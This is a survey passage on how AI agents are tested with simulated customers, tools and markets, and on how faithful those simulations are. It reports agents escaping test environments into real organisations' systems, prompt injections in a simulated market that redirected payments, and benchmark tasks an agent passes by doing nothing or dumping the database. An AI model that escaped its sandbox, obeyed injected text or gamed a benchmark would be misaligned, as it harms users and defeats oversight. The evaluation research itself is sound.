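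In two runs, the agent failed even though it had done nothing wrong. In a retail run, the agent asked for final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated customer agreed but put the stop marker in the same message, which ended the run before the agent could make the change. In an airline run, the simulated customer's prompt said to ask for a human representative if the outbound flight was unavailable. It was, but the customer accepted the agent's offer to look for another flight.

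These counts give a rough estimate of how many failures the simulated customer caused. GPT-4.1 failed 44% of its airline runs, and the reviewers found 13 task-ending errors per 100 airline conversations. If each error spoiled a different run, and the sample resembled the scored runs, the simulated customer caused about 30% of the airline failures. The same calculation gives about 46% for retail and 9% for telecom. The samples are small, so these figures could be far off, but they are too large to ignore when two agents' scores differ by a few points.

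Customer errors lower pass^k even more. If they cause 13% of runs to fail at random, a perfect agent scores 0.87 at $k=1$ and 0.57 at $k=4$. A low pass^4 can therefore reflect an unreliable customer as well as an unreliable agent.

A simulated user can also give away its goal too early or slip into the assistant's role, two faults that the reviewers' categories don't include. Both appear in a mild form in John Smith's published conversation. The agent asks him for a phone number, a customer number, or a name and date of birth. He gives his phone number and his name, then adds, "Let me know if you need anything else to proceed," which is what a representative would say. In a worse case, the customer starts proposing solutions to the agent. Developers train chat models to write the helper's side of a conversation, and prompting doesn't easily remove this habit.

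A simulated customer who ends the call early lowers the agent's score, while one who volunteers everything at once raises it because the agent doesn't have to ask. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. Reviewers can find broken instructions by reading transcripts, but transcripts alone don't show how often real customers volunteer information, so researchers have also had people play the customer.

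Barres and colleagues credit the mock phone for the lower error rate in telecom. The drop in total errors, from 20 in 50 retail conversations to 8 in 50 telecom conversations, is probably real, but the drop in task-ending errors, from 6 to 3, could be chance. In all 8 telecom errors, the customer wrote the transfer marker before the agent had made the transfer. The program could prevent this by ignoring the marker until the agent makes the transfer. A second language model could also check the customer's messages, but it would add cost and could make mistakes itself. The airline and retail customers still had no tools of their own in τ²-bench.

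### Faulty tasks and their correction

The task itself can also be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used tests of agents, including τ-bench, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that returns empty messages passes. This agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scores 35%.

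A working agent can fail these tasks by giving in to the customer, and an agent that refuses for the right reason deserves the point, so not every airline score is 38 points too high. But the score doesn't distinguish that agent from one that did nothing, and an airline score below 38% is no evidence of skill. Zhu and colleagues also found that 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks only require the agent's messages to contain certain text from the database, so an agent that copies out the entire database passes them.

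Other tasks had wrong answer keys. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon rechecked both sets and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. In one retail task, the expected solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Some customers asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had several. In one airline task, the key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. The corrected answer is to issue nothing, which is fair to agents that follow the policy but adds another task that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

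Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The problems include wrong passenger details, answer keys that contradict the policy, and flights whose dates have already passed. The leaderboard now bases its main results on the other 26 tasks, where the best of the 13 listed agents scores 83.1%. Each task counts for almost four percentage points.

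Sierra instead repaired the tasks. τ³-bench includes more than 75 fixes that correct expected actions and clarify ambiguous instructions. Many came from the Amazon audit and some from Anthropic. An agent's score on the original airline tasks is therefore not comparable with its score on the 26-task subset or on τ³-bench, even with the same simulated customer.

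## Stand-ins for tools, services and other agents

Nearly every test of an agent needs a substitute for real software. In τ-bench, for example, a language model plays the customer and Python code simulates the shop. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives three reasons not to use a company's live tools: they limit how many requests a program can send, a wrong call could change real customers' data, and many have no separate copy for testing.

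The substitutes differ in how freely they can respond. The difference shows when an agent cancels an order and then looks it up to check, because the order should now appear as cancelled.

### Fixed replies and recordings

Programmers have long used *mocks* to test software. A mock takes the place of a function and returns a reply written in advance. If a mock of an order lookup always returns an active order, it will still do so after the agent cancels the order, unless the programmer wrote a second reply for that case. Mocks are good enough for checking that an agent formats a call correctly or reacts sensibly to an error message. They work badly for longer tasks, because the right reply depends on what the agent has already done.

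A stand-in can replay recorded replies, which saves the programmer from writing them. The test stores requests that earlier programs sent to the real service, along with the service's replies. When the agent sends a request, the stand-in looks for a match and returns the stored reply. These replies are genuine, including their odd formats and error messages, and they stay the same when the service changes. This stability matters for tests built on public APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* that many of the APIs needed for an existing test of tool use were no longer available.

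Playback fails when the agent does something new. If the agent cancels an order and then looks it up, the recording may supply an outdated answer from before the cancellation or contain no matching request. Recordings of telephone callers had the same limitation.

### Working replicas

A replica has its own state and code that takes each call and the current state and produces a reply and a new state. When an agent cancels an order, the code changes a field in the database, and a later lookup reads that field, so the reply is correct even if nobody foresaw this sequence of calls. The shop in τ-bench and the mock phone in τ²-bench are small replicas. A test can also use a copy of a website on a private server, a database filled with invented customers, or a software project in a *container*, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs.

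A replica behaves differently from the real system wherever its builder left something out. A real order system might reject the cancellation because the parcel has just left the warehouse, or it might not respond for a minute. An agent can do well on a replica that lacks these complications and then handle them badly with the real system. Copying the real software helps, but the copied data gets old, and the copy may depend on outside services that the test can't include. Replicas also take work to build. The customer-support test mentioned above has 281 tools, and writing a small working system behind each would be a large project.

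### Language models that write the reply

A *tool simulator* is a language model that stands in for a real tool. It reads a description of the tool and of the scenario, then writes a reply in the format the real tool uses. The simulated tool can return different results in different scenarios without anyone writing new code.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that simulates tools. The model receives the history of the run and the agent's latest call, and returns a result or an error message. The prompt tells it to check first that the call is readable, that the tool exists and that no required value is missing, and then to write a realistic reply with specific details, such as a file called "ProjectReport 2024 Q1.pdf" instead of "file1.txt".

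Since the model makes these details up, it has to keep its later replies consistent with them. To answer the lookup correctly, it has to find the cancellation in the history and work out what follows from it. In a long run it may miss such a change, and a file that the agent deleted can reappear in the next directory listing. The model can also invent records, which *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes as the main failure of simulators that rely on a prompt alone. Once one reply mentions a non-existent account, later replies build on it.

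Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early simulator of this kind, in 2023. They wanted to find dangerous mistakes by agents with high-stakes tools, without building the tools or risking real damage. GPT-4 wrote the tools' replies, and a language model also judged whether the agent had done something harmful. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported would be valid in the real world. That is accurate enough for finding faults, but not for estimating how often the agent would cause harm.

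A tool simulator also makes rare faults easy to produce. In an example from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the model simulates a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, as specified in its prompt. When the agent installs a large package, the download finishes, the unpacking fails, and a later check shows that the disk is full. To produce the same fault on a real machine, a tester would have to set up the machine first.

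### How accurate the replies are

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models keep track of a tool's state. Each model received the complete state before a call, the call and the tool's code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state, and a program compared both with the result of running the code. The test used 400 calls from 167 small simulated systems. It covered seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

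| Changes the call should make | Calls | New state entirely correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% to 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22% to 50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5% to 17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4% to 28% |

The models got the state right for 10% to 23% of all the calls that changed something. The score in the last row is higher than it might be because some large updates only repeat one simple change many times. One wrong field made the whole state count as wrong, and a model can't know some fields, such as timestamps, without running the code. Newer models, or the same models with reasoning switched on, may do better.

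The error often didn't show in the reply. When a call should have made three or more changes and the model got the state wrong, four of the seven models still wrote exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. A simulator could confirm the cancellation but never record the refund. The agent couldn't notice until it looked up the refund several steps later, and an engineer reading the trajectory might blame the agent.

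An older paper, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), also found state changes difficult. Its best result on non-trivial changes in text-based environments was 59.9%, with GPT-4. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that models have got worse.

Some developers have the simulator keep a written record of the state. In *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, a fact may enter the record only if it was part of the initial state or a tool with write permission created it, and every reply must agree with the record. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) has a separate model keep the record, copying file contents and other exact values word for word and marking anything it saw only in part. A record should prevent many invented accounts and reappearing files. But a language model still has to update it,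 and the models that Liu and colleagues tested made mistakes even when given the full state, so running the tool's own code is safer when it is available.

How closely a simulated reply must match a real one depends on its content. *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares simulated replies with recorded ones and divides their content into three types. The result of a calculation, or the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. The version number of software that was already on the machine only needs to be plausible, and a process number or timestamp only needs the right format and range. A language model then rates each reply for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

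On this test, the Qwen Team's own simulator, which it had trained on records of real environments, came first of 16 models with 58.7 points out of 100. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 58.3. The scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct replies. They varied more between types of tool than between these two models. The best score for software engineering tools was 68.5, but for web search only 37.8, because a model can't deduce what a web page currently contains.

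Guo and colleagues trained a small model to simulate APIs, using about 95,000 requests and replies, most of them from real APIs. They scored each model's replies from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the real ones. On APIs it had seen in training, the small model scored between 74 and 86, while GPT-4o, working from the documentation, scored between 10 and 15. On successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, the small model scored 35.6 and GPT-4o 13.4. Much of what the small model learned was therefore specific to particular services.

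Guo and colleagues also tested whether the simulator affects an agent's score, which matters more to a developer than similar wording. They ran several agents on 158 tasks with the real APIs, with the trained simulator and with GPT-4o as the simulator. The agents scored about as well with the trained simulator as with the real APIs, but much lower with GPT-4o. Most of the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues studied had the opposite effect and made the agent look better than it did with people. A developer therefore can't assume that simulation always raises an agent's score. Guo and colleagues removed every task in which a real API was unavailable, so their comparison doesn't show how agents cope with broken services.

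### OpenAI's simulator for coding tools

OpenAI has combined several of these methods. Before it releases a model, it replays real conversations up to some point, lets the new model continue, and counts how often the model misbehaves. When the new model is a coding agent, it soon needs tools to continue. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) notes that reconstructing everything the agent might interact with can be impossible in practice, while letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

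The simulation used about 120,000 trajectories in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. The trajectories were a random sample of the runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in the original runs. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 took over as the agent for the final turn, which can contain many tool calls, and GPT-5.4 wrote the tools' replies with the help of four aids.

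- **The original trajectory.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. For a similar call it can adapt the old result. The recording also contains temporary failures, which Williams and colleagues want to keep because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. This aid is less useful when the new agent takes a very different route.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the project in a container, including files that the employee had not yet added to the project's history. It can run a command there and return the real output, as long as the command doesn't need the network or anything else outside the container.
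- **A database of past calls.** Calls and replies from other conversations show the simulator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator can look things up in network services but can't change anything in them.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a run and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped by itself, and the benefits added up. They had also used agents to improve the prompts for the simulator and the judge, alternating between the two over eight rounds.

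This is strong evidence that the aids make tool replies look more realistic. The judge did no better than chance at spotting the simulated ending, even though it could have used differences in style between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But the result applies to only one judge. A stronger model, or an engineer who knows the project, might notice what it missed. The judge and the simulator also both ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may overlook the simulator's mistakes.

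More importantly, a reply can look real and be false. If the simulator reports that all of a project's tests passed when three would have failed, the text may still be convincing, and the judge had no copy of the project to check it against. The agent would then stop working on a program that is still broken, and the run would not show how it would have handled the three failures. An average near 50% could also hide differences between tasks, with the judge usually right about some kinds of run and usually wrong about others.

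In a second check, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic with simulated tools and compared its rates of misbehaviour with those in the real runs. According to OpenAI's June 2026 summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, the rates were "just about" within error bars. This supports using the simulator to estimate how common these kinds of misbehaviour are, but it doesn't show that each run went as it would have with real tools. A company without OpenAI's recordings and saved code also could not give its simulator the same help.

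### A simulated market

Agents may also have to deal with other agents that have their own goals, as when a shopping agent negotiates with agents that represent shops. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market for studying this, built by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. There are separate markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

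One customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The score for a purchase is

$$U = V\times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price paid and $V$ is what the order is worth to her, set at twice its average price. $F$ is 1 if the restaurant meets all her requirements and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dish costs $11 on average, so $V$ is $22. If her agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant, she gains $12. If the restaurant has no live music, she loses the $10. Adding up these amounts gives the total benefit to customers, which Bansal and colleagues compared with the best possible total.

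When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that best total. Agents did worse when they had to search, and worse again when the search returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 in the restaurant market reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

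Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and seldom chose the third. But a business's position in the search results made little difference to the stronger models. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses could gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell. A test that showed the agent all the offers at once would not have revealed the effect of arrival order.

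Simulated businesses could also put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards and reviews, or text made to look like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

These results come from tests of particular models from 2025 under one set of market rules. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from extra search results comes partly from the design of their experiment. No people took part, and neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier sales. In a real market, customers might stop using an agent that always took the first offer, and a restaurant that invented awards might get a bad reputation.

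Comparing models is also harder in a market full of agents, because replacing one agent changes the conditions for all the others. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, therefore starts every test from the same saved state, created by having 100 agents on the same model trade for 30 simulated days. Each test then switches the same 20 agents to the model being tested, while the other 80 keep the original one. All 100 agents keep their possessions and history.

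### Keeping tests away from real systems

The type of stand-in affects what an agent can damage. A mock, a recording or a language model that only writes text is not connected to a real account. A replica is equally safe if it has no outside connection, but agents often need to download software or search the web, and any such connection is a possible way out. Read-only access prevents changes to a service, but a search query can still send confidential text to the service's operator. OpenAI's arrangement lowers the risk by giving the read-only connection to the tool simulator instead of the agent.

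Tests on a real platform need the most care. Facebook's engineers, for example, had to keep the bots in WW away from real users. Testers have to confine the agent through the network, accounts and permissions they set up. They can't rely on telling it to stay inside the test, because one purpose of testing is to find out whether it follows such instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three real organisations during security tests that it had set up incorrectly. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI described how its agents got out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

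## How the fidelity of a simulated user is measured

A tester can check a tool simulator by running the real tool's code on the same call and comparing the two replies. A simulated customer can't be checked this way because several different replies to the same message can be normal. A real customer who hears "What is your order number?" might give it, go and look for it, or complain about having to look.

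Researchers compare simulated users with real ones indirectly. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely simulated users act like real ones. *Outcome calibration* is how closely the agent's successes and failures with simulated users match those with real users.

### Predicting the next reply

The simplest check stops a recorded conversation just before one of the user's turns and has the simulated user supply that turn. Schatzmann and colleagues did this in 2005 with recorded travel bookings. They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin users to 90% of the recordings. Then they gave each one the system's turns from the other 10%, along with the conversation so far and the caller's goal. They compared dialogue acts and slots, ignoring the wording and the particular city or date:

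$$\text{precision}=100\times\frac{\text{correct acts}}{\text{acts in the simulated reply}}\qquad \text{recall}=100\times\frac{\text{correct acts}}{\text{acts in the real reply}}$$

Suppose the caller gave a departure city and a date, and the simulated user gives a departure city, an airline and a "yes". One of the simulated user's three acts matches the caller's, so precision is 33%. It reproduced one of the caller's two acts, so recall is 50%.

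Pietquin's user did best, with a precision of 40.16 and a recall of 33.38. The bigram user scored 17.83 and 21.66. Its precision was especially low because it produced far too many acts, most of them wrong.

This check catches replies that don't fit the question. But even a perfect simulated user would score well below 100%, because people in the same situation give different answers, and one that always gives the most common answer can score higher. Suppose 60% of callers answer a question with "yes" and 40% with "no". A simulated user that answers in the same proportions matches the recorded reply 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always says "yes" matches it 60% of the time.

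The check also returns to the recorded conversation before every turn, so a simulated user's mistakes never build up. A simulated user that would contradict itself in a conversation built on its own earlier turns may still score well.

### Comparing averages

Schatzmann and colleagues also had each simulated user hold 150 complete conversations, and compared these with the recordings on length, number of acts per turn, mix of acts, and how often and how quickly callers got their booking. They couldn't obtain the four original booking systems, so they wrote a new one that behaved like an average of them. Because callers behave differently with different systems, the researchers accepted any simulated value within the range recorded for the original four.

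The comparison revealed faults that don't show up in single replies. The Levin and Pietquin users completed their flight bookings more often than real callers but took longer, perhaps because real callers hang up when a conversation is going badly. The simulated users also produced too few utterances that the system couldn't interpret.

A matching average is weak evidence of fidelity by itself. Schatzmann and colleagues pointed out that a simulated user could match the average length of real conversations perfectly by always hanging up after that many turns. The three simulated users in their study had a milder version of this fault. Conversations with all three varied too little in length, even though the average for Pietquin's was within two turns of the real one.

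Lack of variety among simulated users can hide an agent's weaknesses. Suppose half of a shop's customers need 4 messages and the other half need 16, while every simulated customer needs 10. Both groups average 10 messages, but an agent that loses track after 12 would fail half the real customers and none of the simulated ones.

Zhou and colleagues used averages in their study of simulated τ-bench customers. For each feature of the customer's messages, they calculated a *Dice score*:

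$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

where $M$ is the value for the simulated customers and $H$ is the value for people. The score is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o, for example, used a politeness marker such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, and people in 15.3%. The score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48. Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 7.

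Short turns score much lower than politeness, even though the gap is 28 percentage points for short turns and 34 for politeness, because the Dice score depends on the ratio between the two values. That ratio is about 29 to 1 for short turns and 3 to 1 for politeness. Rare behaviour can therefore lower the score out of proportion to its importance. In a smaller trial with 50 tasks, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of their turns and GPT-5-mini in 0.0%. The formula gives 0, the worst possible score, for a difference that would hardly affect most agents.

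A Dice score of 100 also doesn't require any variety between customers. If 29% of real customers wrote only short messages and the rest wrote none, simulated customers who each wrote 29% of their messages that way would score 100. Zhou and colleagues measure how much message length varies within each conversation, which wouldn't reveal that the simulated customers are all alike.

### Comparing whole distributions

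A researcher can detect missing variety by sorting conversations into groups according to how the user behaves, then comparing the size of each group. Let $P(c)$ be the share of real conversations in group $c$, and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the two sets of shares, and researchers calculate it in both directions:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}\qquad \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

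The forward version, on the left, is large when simulated users seldom do something that real users often do. The backward version is large when simulated users often do something that real users seldom do. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* combines both kinds of error by comparing each set of shares with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

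All three divergences are 0 when the shares are identical. If half of real users write brief messages but only 10% of simulated users do, the forward divergence is 0.51, the backward divergence 0.37 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.10, using natural logarithms. If no simulated user wrote briefly, the forward divergence would be infinite. Researchers prevent this by adding a small amount to every share, which is called smoothing, so a published Kullback–Leibler figure depends partly on how much they added.

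### Twenty-four simulated users and WildChat

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, applied these formulas to 24 simulated users, 22 of them general-purpose language models and two trained to imitate people. The real users came from 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o had already summarised what the user wanted in each conversation. Each simulated user received each summary as its goal and held its own conversation with an assistant based on a Qwen model.

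A language model then described six aspects of the user's behavior in each conversation, real or simulated: how the user made requests, responded to the assistant, gave background information and wrote, plus two classifications of the user's dialogue acts. The model had to leave out the topic so that two users wouldn't look alike just because both asked about Python. Another model converted each description into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering method sorted these into 500 groups.

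Two samples of real people would also differ a little. To find out how much, Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users, so lower is better.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
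| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to imitate people | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |

For coding, even the best single simulated user had a divergence almost nine times that of other real users. For writing, the best was UserLM-8b, at about twenty times. It may have had an unfair advantage because its training data overlaps with the test conversations. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model came closer to people than the 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks.

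The groups also show what is wrong with a particular simulated user. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected proposed solutions and asked for alternatives much as people do. But it rarely wrote the terse, commanding messages that many people send, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that few people express.

Mixing two simulated users, by choosing one at random for each conversation, sometimes helped. A mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 was slightly closer to people than either model alone. A mixture of Claude Haiku 4.5 and gemma-4-31B, which behave similarly, scored 0.346 on coding, worse than gemma-4-31B alone at 0.297. Many of the 24 simulated users were similar to one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two of them, the divergence was below 0.10, lower than between any of them and real people. An agent that does well with several simulated users may therefore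 just be benefiting from the same unrealistic behaviour several times.

The grouping seems sound. Fifteen people saw sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The ranking of the simulated users also stayed much the same when Mehri and colleagues changed the clustering method or the number of groups.

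The size of the gap is less certain. The real users had all talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model. People adapt to the assistant they are using, so some of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The comparison between real users doesn't include that difference. GPT-4o's summaries may also have left out background that would have helped the simulated users behave more like the original people.

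Even if the shares matched closely, the simulated users might not behave in the right way at the right time. The share of angry users could be correct even if simulated users got angry over easy requests and stayed calm when the agent performed very badly. A program that repeated the lines of randomly chosen recorded users, whatever the agent wrote, would also come out close to real users by this measure.

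### Asking a judge

A judge who reads whole conversations may notice faults that nobody thought to count, such as a reply that makes no sense. Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, had 30 college students read 180 conversations between a physics tutoring program and its pupils. A quarter of the pupils were real. The rest were simulated pupils of three kinds, all of which reused real pupils' answers. One kind chose answers at random, ignoring the question. Another answered each question correctly as often as real pupils did. The most elaborate was more likely to answer correctly if it had correctly answered the previous question on the same topic.

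Two judges rated each conversation, and they agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Their ratings of whether the pupil was a person or a computer were correct 39.44% of the time, counting "cannot tell" as wrong. Among the ratings that gave a definite answer, about 55% were correct.

The averages were more useful than the individual ratings. Judges thought the real pupils were human in 48.9% of ratings, the most elaborate simulated pupil in 43.3%, the one with realistic correctness in 41.1% and the random one in 20.0%. Ai and Litman had expected this order, although only the random pupil differed from the others by more than chance could explain. Simple counts, such as the number of words per turn, predicted the ratings of individual conversations poorly but put the four kinds of pupil in the same order.

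Judges can also be wrong about how people behave. Some of the students assumed that a person would write longer answers than a computer, or that only a person would admit to not knowing. A simulated pupil could satisfy such judges by matching their assumptions. Judges took the random pupil for a person in a fifth of their ratings, even though it made no attempt to answer the question.

Researchers now often train a model to be the judge. Google's study of simulated shoppers, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, uses a language model trained on a mixture of human and simulated conversations. For each conversation $c$, it estimates

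$$D(c)=P(\text{the user is a person}\mid c)$$

and a simulated user does well if its conversations get high values. None did. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a blog post that is also called *ConvApparel*, report that the judge recognised nearly all the simulated conversations, even those of a user trained on real shoppers. Flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking gave that user away. Polished writing is probably not the only clue, however. Mehri and colleagues trained a much simpler judge on their descriptions of behaviour, and it told real from simulated users with an accuracy of 91% to 99.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

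A trained judge can be too strict, because it may rely on differences that don't affect the agent's score. For example, if an agent handles "I want to return this" and "i wanna return this" equally well, its score won't change because simulated customers always write the first. Judging one conversation at a time can also be too lenient. A simulated customer who repeated the same convincing conversation in every run would pass each time, even though the tests would cover only one way of behaving.

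### A deliberately bad shopping assistant

Developers use simulated users to test new agents, which may behave unlike any agent in the recordings. Meshi and colleagues therefore measured how users' behaviour changes when the agent changes. They built a good and a bad assistant for choosing clothes. They told the good one to be helpful and gave it a search function that worked properly. They told the bad one to subtly misread keywords and dwell on irrelevant trivia, and its search function used only part of each product's description.

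The 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations, about a fifth of them with the bad assistant. They didn't know there were two assistants, though they had been told to expect an experimental prototype with possible faults. After each shopping task, they reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn. Frustration averaged 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one, while satisfaction averaged 0.23 with the bad assistant and 0.38 with the good one.

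If $x$ is a feeling or a type of behaviour, a realistic simulated user should reproduce the change

$$\Delta=\bar{x}_{\text{bad}}-\bar{x}_{\text{good}}$$

which for people was +0.10 for frustration and −0.15 for satisfaction. Meshi and colleagues call this *counterfactual validation*. The simulated user may learn only from conversations with the good assistant, so it can't simply copy how people reacted to the bad one.

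They tried it on three simulated users based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn. Google had trained the third on the human conversations. According to Meshi and Goldman, the first user stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more of its recommendations, although neither had been given any conversations with that assistant.

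This suggests that they had learned something about how people react to poor service. The evidence is better for the direction of the change than for its size, because Meshi and colleagues used a language model to rate users' feelings from the transcripts, and it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants compared with the participants' own ratings. They also tested only one kind of bad assistant. A simulated shopper who is annoyed by irrelevant trivia might still accept a wrong refund without complaint. Even a crude rule that added an angry sentence after every unhelpful reply would also move frustration in the right direction.

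### Comparing the agent's results

Similarity to people doesn't guarantee a correct score for the agent. Meshi and colleagues cite work by Bernard and Balog from 2024, which found that making a simulated user more like people does not necessarily make it better at predicting a system's performance. (Resemblance and outcome calibration also come apart among models trained to imitate users, which a later section covers.)

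Zhou and colleagues measured outcome calibration directly, adapting a formula from *Lost in Simulation*. They sorted tasks into five groups by difficulty, using the agent's average success rate across all the simulated customers. The *expected calibration error* is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

where $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the agent's success rates in that group with simulated and with real customers. Lower is better.

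Grouping tasks by difficulty stops some errors from cancelling out. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. An agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones with simulated customers, but on 80% and 60% with people. Its overall success rate is 70% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Errors can still cancel out within a group if the agent fails some tasks only with simulated customers and an equal number of others only with people.

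Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people attempt the same tasks, and the error between groups was 0.081. An error of about 0.1 for a simulated customer is therefore close to the lowest value this experiment could detect.

The agent's success rate can also match its rate with real customers only because two errors in the simulation cancel out. Simulated customers might volunteer every detail, which makes the agent's task easier, but end conversations too soon, which makes it harder. If a developer then improves how the agent asks for missing details, its score will change little, because the simulated customers never left any out. A simulation that is well calibrated for one agent may therefore not be for the next.

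### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a single score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100\,(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four $D$ terms are average Dice scores for communication style, the amount of information given, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Eval measures how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a post-conversation survey. It equals 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average absolute difference between the two sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another, the index was 92.7, which is a realistic maximum. The best simulated customer scored 76.0.

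The six parts have equal weight in the formula but unequal influence on the ranking. Among the 16 simulated customers in the paper's main table, the term for calibration error ranges only from 78 to 90, so it can shift the index by about 2 points. The term for information ranges from 19.5 to 88.9 and can shift it by almost 12. A developer who mainly wants to know the agent's success rate would probably want calibration error to have more influence than information.

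Weighting the index's six parts differently can change how the models rank. GPT-5.1 scores 73.5 and GPT-4o scores 71.2, but if outcome calibration counted for half and the other five parts shared the rest, GPT-4o would lead by 78.9 to 77.2. GPT-4o has the lowest calibration error in the table, though several other models are within the margin of error. Its communication style is among the least human, with an average Dice score of 31.5.

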